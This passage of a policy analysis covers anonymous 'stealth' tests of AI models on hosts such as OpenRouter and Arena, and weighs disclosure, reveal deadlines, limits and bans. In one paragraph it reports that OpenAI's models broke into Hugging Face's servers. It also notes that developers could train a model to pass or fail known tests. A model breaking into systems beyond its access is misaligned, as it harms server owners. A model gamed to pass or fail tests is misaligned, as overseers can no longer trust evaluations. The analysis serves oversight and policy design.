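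The public also lost a possible source of test results. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt may not have been complete, because the National Law Review cites a July CAISI judgment on the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

### How much of this needs to be secret?

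TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House has argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass or fail. Results can be sensitive too. If a model finds a new way into a hospital's computers, publishing the details before the hospital can fix the flaw would help attackers.

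Semafor's commentary adds that early access could give the government a head start on attacking and defending computer systems, a head start it would want to keep private. Developers also need confidence that the government won't leak their models. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become targets for attackers.

These arguments are much weaker for the basic rules. An attacker would gain little from knowing how long a review can last, what outcomes are possible or how a company can appeal. Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is harder to judge, because the government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists, and publishing them could show attackers which organisations have powerful models. But the government could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming any.

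Secret rules also favour the companies that have read them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. A developer that doesn't know what the review involves may decide not to take part, and the government would then know less about new models.

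Without published rules, the public can't tell whether officials are treating companies fairly. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had. Semafor's commentary compares AI models with medicines and cars, which governments don't approve through secret tests.

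Protect Democracy argues that secrecy also makes safety work harder. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Other developers could learn from these accounts but couldn't find out whether the federal review tests for the same kind of failure.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that the government publish the thresholds for review and keep the test methods classified. Export-control rules have worked this way for decades. For example, they specified the encryption key lengths that companies needed to worry about, while the government kept its methods of assessing encryption secret. For AI, officials could publish a training-compute threshold or a description of the abilities that lead to a review, and use classified tests on the models that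 qualify.

The comparison is imperfect because a company knows the length of an encryption key from its own design but has to test a model to learn how well it can hack. Training compute is easier to measure, but De Mooy acknowledges that developers can stay just below a threshold or improve a model cheaply after its main training. She would therefore use the public threshold only to decide which models need a closer look. A developer planning a stealth test would still know from it whether to contact the government first.

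De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. Developers would receive written reasons and could appeal. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Yearly totals would be unlikely to expose a stealth test that lasts a few weeks, so developers would lose little secrecy.

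### Were British testers allowed to see new models?

The UK's AI Security Institute normally tests major models before release under voluntary arrangements with their developers. It didn't get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September for approved partners. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

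Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official, who told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". It is unclear whether this policy is why the institute didn't receive Mythos 5.1.

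The US government is supposed to see a covered model before "other trusted partners" do, so the request fits the order's text if the British institute counts as one of those partners. But in mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The White House may since have reversed its decision to block British testing, according to reports from *The Telegraph* relayed on 11 October in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

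A stealth test could undermine this kind of control. If a US developer put an unreviewed model on an open marketplace such as OpenRouter, British officials could try it at the same time as everyone else, though OpenRouter's ban on bypassing safeguards would limit their tests.

### What would Congress require?

Two proposals in Congress would require disclosure or notification. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce transparency duties, independent audits and security testing for frontier models. It was still a discussion draft when the Congressional Research Service described it on 9 July. De Mooy reports that it uses the same training threshold as California's law.

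The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. Representative Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced the bill, which covers models based on their abilities, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Neither proposal appears to have become law. The incident bill could bring a stealth model to Congress's attention, but only after someone had reported a serious incident involving it.

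## Which rules could govern stealth tests, and how do they compare?

No government appears to have written a rule specifically for stealth tests. A release-policy body that wanted one could choose among six options or combine several:

1. apply no special rule
2. require a label with a few minimum facts
3. require confidential notification, so that an authority or the host platform holds the developer's name
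4. set a deadline for the reveal
5. limit a test's length, users and number of variants
6. ban stealth tests of models above a capability threshold

Arena's operators have defended a position close to having no special rule. The label adapts a proposal for AI models in general, and the limit on variants comes from Singh and colleagues. For stealth tests, nobody appears to have proposed confidential notification, the reveal deadline, the limits on length and users, or the capability ban. These were devised for this comparison and borrow from existing rules on share offerings, radio equipment and clinical trials.

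### When is a secret worth keeping?

One way to compare the options is to keep a fact secret only while the value of hiding it, discounted by the chance that it has leaked, exceeds the cost to those who lack it. This decision rule is also a construction. Let V be the daily value of the secret if nobody has found it out, p the chance that it has leaked, and C the daily cost to the people who don't know it. Secrecy is then worthwhile while:

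V × (1 − p) > C

Whether to disclose a fact about a stealth test depends on the fact and on who would learn it. A contact address for reports of harm has almost no value as a secret, so it should be public from the first day. Even if a name is worth hiding from rivals, it may not be worth hiding from officials.

A leak usually reduces the value of secrecy (V) more than the cost to users (C), so the formula discounts only V. A rival can act on a good guess about who made a model, but a company's lawyers need confirmation before they can approve a supplier.

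Names can leak very quickly, as Ox Alpha's did. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) reports that just two of the model's published specifications, its maximum input and output lengths, narrowed OpenRouter's catalogue from 422 models to six. But one of the 20 stealth releases Xi lists had stayed anonymous for more than eight months.

All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| | Small model | Strong coding model | Model with dangerous cyber abilities |
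|---|---|---|---|
| Daily value of hiding the name (V) | $2,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance each day that the name leaks | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Daily cost to people who lack the facts (C) | $500 | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Time for which public secrecy is worthwhile | 27 days | 4.5 days | None |
| Daily cost of telling officials in confidence | $40 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Daily benefit of telling officials in confidence | $10 | $5,000 | $400,000 |

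The small model has 1,000 users a day, and not knowing the developer costs each of them an average of 50 cents in wasted time or added risk, or $500 a day in total. The chance that the name is still secret after t days is 0.95^t. Discounted by this chance, the value of secrecy falls from $2,000 to $500 after 27 days. It then equals the users' total daily loss, so the developer should give its name.

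The coding model has 50,000 daily users, who lose 40 cents each. Its name is worth far more, but many more people are trying to work it out. The secret is worth about $24,000 a day after four days and about $17,000 after five, which is less than the $20,000 that users lose each day.

Suppose the dangerous model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of an attack costing $1 billion, and that defenders could prevent half the damage if they knew about the model. The expected cost of their ignorance is $500,000 a day, so secrecy isn't worthwhile even before anything leaks. If a confidential warning to officials and major software companies removed 80% of that cost, $100,000 a day would remain. The developer could then justify hiding its name from the public for about two days.

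In the last two rows, a confidential filing adds an assumed 2% chance of exposing the name. For the small model, officials would gain too little to justify that risk, so the developer shouldn't have to file. For the other two models, filing is clearly worthwhile.

Doubling or halving C changes the answer by only about two days for the coding model, because its secret leaks fast, but by nearly two weeks for the small model. The developer also knows V better than anyone else and has a reason to exaggerate it. A body would therefore do better to use the formula to set rules for broad classes of model than to argue about each test.

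The formula also covers only secrecy. Telling officials about a dangerous model doesn't make it safe to offer that model to everyone.

### No special rule

Without a special rule, stealth tests would remain subject to ordinary privacy, consumer and AI laws, and hosts would write their own terms. In an introduction to its site, LMArena argued that the more unreleased models people can test, the more they can influence AI. In a reply to Singh and colleagues quoted by The Decoder, it said that private testing is "a positive thing" if it helps developers suit millions of people's preferences.

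Hosts have also improved their terms without a regulator. Arena now requires written confirmation that a model scored before release is the one the developer will release, and OpenRouter now makes training on prompts depend on what each listing discloses. No marketplace or arena test appears to have caused confirmed serious harm, so regulating now might burden useful tests for little benefit.

But Arena tightened its rules only after the Llama 4 dispute. Hosts also have little commercial reason to protect people who aren't their customers, such as shoppers whose addresses a programmer pastes into a prompt. Since leaks can go unnoticed for years, the lack of known harm supports a light rule better than it supports no rule.

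### A label with minimum facts

A short label could tell users what they most need to know without naming the developer. In *AI Model Facts*, published on the website of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault proposes a fact sheet for every new base model. The sheet could list the model's release date, knowledge cutoff and languages, the location of the company's headquarters, links to its terms, and results on standard benchmarks.

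Perault wasn't writing about stealth tests, and a link to the company's own terms would reveal who it was. A version for stealth tests could require four facts instead:

- whether the provider keeps prompts, and for how long
- whether it trains on them
- the country where it processes them
- a contact who answers reports of harm

The host could run the contact address and forward messages, so the developer could stay anonymous. Standard wording would also have helped Ox Alpha's users, who had to compare conflicting promises from two hosts.

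The label would probably survive a legal challenge in the United States. Perault explains that courts mainly uphold compulsory commercial disclosures when they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court objected to a California law that made companies give opinions on the risks their services posed to children. Whether a provider keeps prompts is a much simpler factual question.

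Country is the hardest item on the label. A Chinese company can process prompts in the United States, so users can't tell from where their prompts are processed whose laws bind the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that US companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of that use is hard to track. The Trump administration has considered making US companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A company that had built its customer service on Ox Alpha couldn't have complied with such a rule before the model's developer was revealed.

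Adding the developer's home country to the label would solve this but narrow the list of possible developers, bringing back some of the bias that anonymity is meant to remove. A body could instead require the home country only when the provider keeps prompts, because a foreign government might then be able to demand them.

A host can't see whether an anonymous provider deletes its prompts, and a label doesn't change that. But a label does replace a vague assurance with a specific statement. If the statement is false, the host knows whom to pursue, and a regulator has a definite claim to disprove.

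Labeling only stealth models would also be too lenient on named products. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Hosts could avoid this problem by putting the same label on every listing.

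### Confidential notification

US rules on share offerings already allow confidential notification. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2012, "emerging growth companies", which are mostly young or small, have been able to submit their first drafts confidentially. The SEC opened this route to all companies in 2017 and widened it again in March 2025, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements*. SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises it, while rivals may not know that it plans to sell shares.

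This secrecy ends when the company publishes its registration statement, which it must do at least 15 days before the road show (the presentations that promote the shares to investors), according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Expands Confidential Review Process for Draft Registration Statements*. Its earlier drafts become public too. If there is no road show, the deadline is 15 days before the registration takes effect. The SEC releases its staff's comments and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements*.

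A company can even withhold the names of its underwriters, the banks that will sell the shares, from the first draft of its registration statement if it names them later, according to Linklaters' *SEC expands confidential submission options for registration statements*.

No compliance rate seems to be available, but a company is unlikely to skip the publication step because it can't sell the shares until the registration takes effect. A rule on stealth tests could work the same way if hosts couldn't open a listing until they had the developer's details.

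Under the SEC's practice, investors get the full documents before they buy, whereas people use a stealth model before they learn who made it. The practice therefore supports keeping a model secret from the public while officials review it, but it isn't a precedent for hiding the model's maker from its users.

The filing for a stealth test could be one page with the legal names of the developer and the provider, the code name, the hosts, the dates of the test and a contact who replies within a day. For an ordinary model, the host could keep the page and give it to an authority after a report of serious harm. For a model near the frontier, the developer would also file it with the authority before the test, along with the results of any tests for dangerous abilities.

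Developers may reply that every copy of a secret can leak and that officials would rarely need most of the names. They are right about small models, as the example above shows, and letting the host keep the page adds almost no risk because the host normally knows its provider already. For stronger models, the law should state that the filing is exempt from public-records requests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the 2012 statute's confidentiality doesn't cover the SEC's wider scheme, so companies using that scheme should request confidential treatment separately.

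A filing that only officials see can still raise a free-speech problem in the United States. Perault notes that the appeals court applied the First Amendment to reports that went only to the government. Requiring names, dates and contacts should be legally safer than requiring opinions about future risks, and a requirement to file detailed predictions could fail a First Amendment challenge.

Confidential notification helps after an accident, when somebody has to find the developer quickly, but it doesn't tell users where their prompts went. A rule meant to protect ordinary users as well would need to combine it with a label.

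### A deadline for the reveal

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses deadlines to protect product launches. A company generally needs the FCC's authorisation before it can sell a phone or other radio device, and the FCC makes much of the application public when it grants authorisation. Without some delay, rivals could see photographs of a new phone before its launch.

The FCC's *Short Term Confidentiality Policy* (2018) let a company keep selected attachments private for 45 days after the authorisation. The company could request 45-day extensions in writing, which the agency granted case by case. By October 2020, the limit was 180 calendar days from the authorisation, according to an FCC presentation (2020). A company that needed more time could withdraw its application and file again later.

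The FCC lets a company that gives good reasons keep a block diagram, which shows how a device's parts connect, confidential for the long term, but not photographs of the outside or anything the public generally knows. Rules for stealth tests should similarly allow long-term secrecy for a model's training methods but not for its maker's name.

The FCC's files become public automatically when the confidentiality period ends, so disclosure doesn't depend on the company remembering or choosing to publish. A host could do the same with a stealth model by keeping the developer's name on file and adding it to the listing on a set date. The period would have to start at a different point, though, because the FCC counts from the authorisation, which comes before sales begin, while a stealth test exposes users from its first day.

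A reasonable version might set the limit at 30 days from the first public access on any host. All the completed tests with known dates fit within that limit, but the eight-month case in Xi's list, which appears to be Big Pickle on OpenCode, does not. Big Pickle's provider may keep prompts and train on them, so for most of a year its users have been supplying data to a company they can't identify.

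The formula would give a strong coding model less than a week. But a single limit of 30 days is easier to apply, and developers of popular models tend to say the models are theirs sooner anyway. Arena's two-week deadline for models scored before release is also shorter than 30 days.

The best argument against a deadline is that it would expose failures. A start-up might skip a public trial if it would be named as the developer of a model that did poorly. A body could meet this objection by letting a developer stay anonymous if it withdraws the model within the 30 days, deletes every prompt and has no unresolved report of serious harm. The host would still keep the developer's name on file for several years in case a problem emerged later.

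Developers could try to restart the time limit by giving the same model a new code name, so the host should count from the first appearance of any model from the same training run. The host should also publish the differences between the tested and released models, so that users can tell whether their experience of the preview still applies. Xi found that Ox Alpha accepted 1,048,576 tokens at a time, while the released model, GLM-5.3-Flash, accepted 1,310,720. Polaris Alpha, an earlier stealth model that OpenAI released as GPT-5.1, accepted 262,144 tokens during testing and about 400,000 after release.

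### Limits on length, users and variants

Private testing lets a developer choose its highest-scoring variant, whose score is partly luck. To limit this, Singh and colleagues suggested capping each developer's private variants on Arena, for example at three at once. They would apply the cap to the whole company, because outsiders can't check which variants belong to which model. They also proposed permanently publishing every variant's score and the total number tested. They accept that private testing has good uses, including giving developers the anonymity they need before a release.

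How much the cap helps depends on how it works. If three equally good variants get 3,000 votes each, the best score will exceed their true score by about 5 points on average, compared with 13 points for 27 variants. But if the cap only limits how many variants a developer can test at once, a developer limited to three could test nine groups in turn and still choose among 27. Elsewhere in the study, Singh and colleagues describe a cap for each model launch, which would prevent this.

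Medicine has faced the same problem of selective reporting. A drug company that runs several trials and publishes only the favourable ones makes its drug look better than it is. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors to register most trials beyond the earliest stage on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database. They must do so within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, so the record exists before anyone knows the result.

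Sponsors must normally report results within a year of the last measurement for the trial's main outcome. If regulators haven't yet approved the product, the sponsor can certify this and delay the results by up to two more years. For some medical devices, even the registration stays private until the device is cleared for sale. The system records a test early and protects commercial secrets by publishing some details later.

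Compliance has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020, *The Lancet*) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any. Deadlines like the FCC's work better because they don't rely on the company to act.

Arena runs the votes and holds the scores, so it wouldn't need to rely on developers to report them. It could record each variant before voting starts, then publish the number of variants and their scores when the developer releases a model. Unlike participants in a clinical trial, Arena's visitors don't learn the sponsor's name in advance, so the comparison with trial registration supports publishing results but doesn't justify hiding developers' names.

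LMArena argued that larger laboratories submit more models because they develop more. A strict cap on variants could therefore hold back a company with many real products. Publishing the number of variants and counting only fresh votes would remove most of the unfair advantage without a cap, so whoever sets the rules should probably try those measures first.

Marketplace tests need different limits. A body could, for example, cap them at 10,000 users and 30 days. This would reduce the amount of data at risk. Developers could object that small tests miss rare faults, but a test of this size could still find fairly rare ones. If a serious fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks, about 300,000 tasks would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is only 30 tasks per user. A developer that wanted to test its servers under heavier load could do so under its own name.

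These limits could also reduce disputes over what counts as evaluation under the state laws. New York's rulemaking office, for instance, might presume that a test within the limits is mainly for evaluation and that a larger one is deployment. Developers would then know how the office would classify a test, and officials wouldn't have to infer a company's motives from its marketing. A court could still read the Act differently.

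### A ban above a capability threshold

A ban on stealth tests would keep models with dangerous abilities out of anonymous public tests. The nearest existing proposal is in a Just Security article, which argues that regulators should be able to test a model before its developer makes it broadly available, and to withhold it if the risks are unacceptable. The article compares this power to stress tests for banks. It would cover both named and anonymous releases, whereas a ban would still let the developer launch the same model under its own name.

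For this reason, critics could call the ban misdirected. A model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous whether or not its developer is named. This objection is largely right, and a body that mainly fears misuse should restrict access to the model. But anonymity adds to the danger because defenders don't know which developer to contact, and the developer loses little under the ban if it can still test the model with vetted partners.

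A ban needs a threshold that developers can apply before a stealth test begins. Because training compute is only a first screen, De Mooy would add tests for dangerous abilities and checks for material changes after training. Under a similar approach, a developer would run a standard set of cyber and biological tests before any anonymous preview. If the model exceeded the danger threshold, the developer could still preview it under its own name, with restricted access.

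If officials set the threshold in secret, the ban could push customers towards Chinese models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five senators wrote to the administration in August, after it had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, to warn that sudden, unexplained limits could have this effect and to ask for a framework set out in law. A published threshold that covered foreign models on US hosts would reduce that risk.

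### Who could enforce these rules?

Most of the developers behind the stealth tests of 2026 are Chinese, so a US or European regulator may have no office to inspect and no local assets to seize. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model prompted investigations in 13 jurisdictions after its January 2025 launch. Italy banned the DeepSeek app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model's weights from other sites.

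Stealth tests are easier to stop than downloads, because access through a host ends when the host closes the listing.

Hosts are therefore the best point of control. Xi's 20 cases came from nine developers but used only three distribution channels. A regulator could require each host to have a completed label and a filing before listing a model, and fine hosts that didn't comply. The host wouldn't have to judge whether the model was safe. To discourage false filings, it could ask for proof of the developer's legal identity and suspend a developer that lied.

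Regulators would still need to check the hosts. Xi cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, in which nearly 46% of the identity checks failed. Technical fingerprints could show that a model probably isn't the one described in its filing. That would justify asking for documents, but fingerprints are too uncertain to justify a fine on their own.

A rule for hosts can also avoid the argument about evaluation by applying to any model that the public can use without knowing its developer, whatever the developer's purpose. The state laws would still decide when a transparency report is due, but the label and the filing would be required for every stealth test.

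Developers could respond by moving to hosts in other countries. HungerG appeared on OpenCode and on Qoder, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, so a US rule might reach only one of the two. But a developer that moves loses part of its audience. Chinese companies use foreign platforms to win foreign programmers, as 极客公园 notes, and Chinese models were the three most used on OpenRouter in October, according to The Straits Times. Few developers would give up those users to avoid a one-page form, but a ban or a tight limit on users would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

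Silent trials would be harder to police because the developer is often also the host. A regulator could require companies to keep a dated record of which model served which users, and to hand it over after an incident. Without this requirement, strict rules for marketplaces might encourage large companies to test new models on their own customers, who have even less chance to refuse.

The options also work well together. A label and a filing kept by the host impose little burden and suit every marketplace test. A 30-day deadline would mostly affect developers that never intended to identify themselves. Filing with an authority makes sense for strong models. Only models with dangerous abilities would justify a ban.

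| Option | Who proposed it | Strongest objection | Reply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | LMArena defends open private testing | Hosts have little reason to protect outsiders | No confirmed serious harm so far | None needed beyond existing law |
| Label with minimum facts | Adapted from Perault | Nobody can easily check that a provider deletes prompts | A specific false statement is easier to punish | Host refuses listings without a label |
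| Confidential notification | Constructed for this comparison, using SEC practice | Every filing can leak | Hosts keep most filings, and only strong models go to an authority | Host refuses listings without a filing, but false names are possible |
| Reveal deadline | Constructed for this comparison, using FCC practice | Developers may test less if failures become public | Anonymity can continue after early withdrawal and deletion of prompts | Host publishes the name automatically, but must detect renamed models |
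| Limits on tests | Singh and colleagues for variants; the rest constructed for this comparison | Small tests miss rare faults, and caps burden large laboratories | 300,000 tasks can reveal fairly rare faults, and publishing variant counts may replace a cap | Users can open extra accounts, and developers can spread tests across hosts |
| Capability ban | Constructed for this comparison; Just Security proposes a wider power | A dangerous model is dangerous under any name | Anonymity makes it harder for defenders to respond, and vetted tests remain possible | Needs testing beforehand and gives developers the most reason to move |
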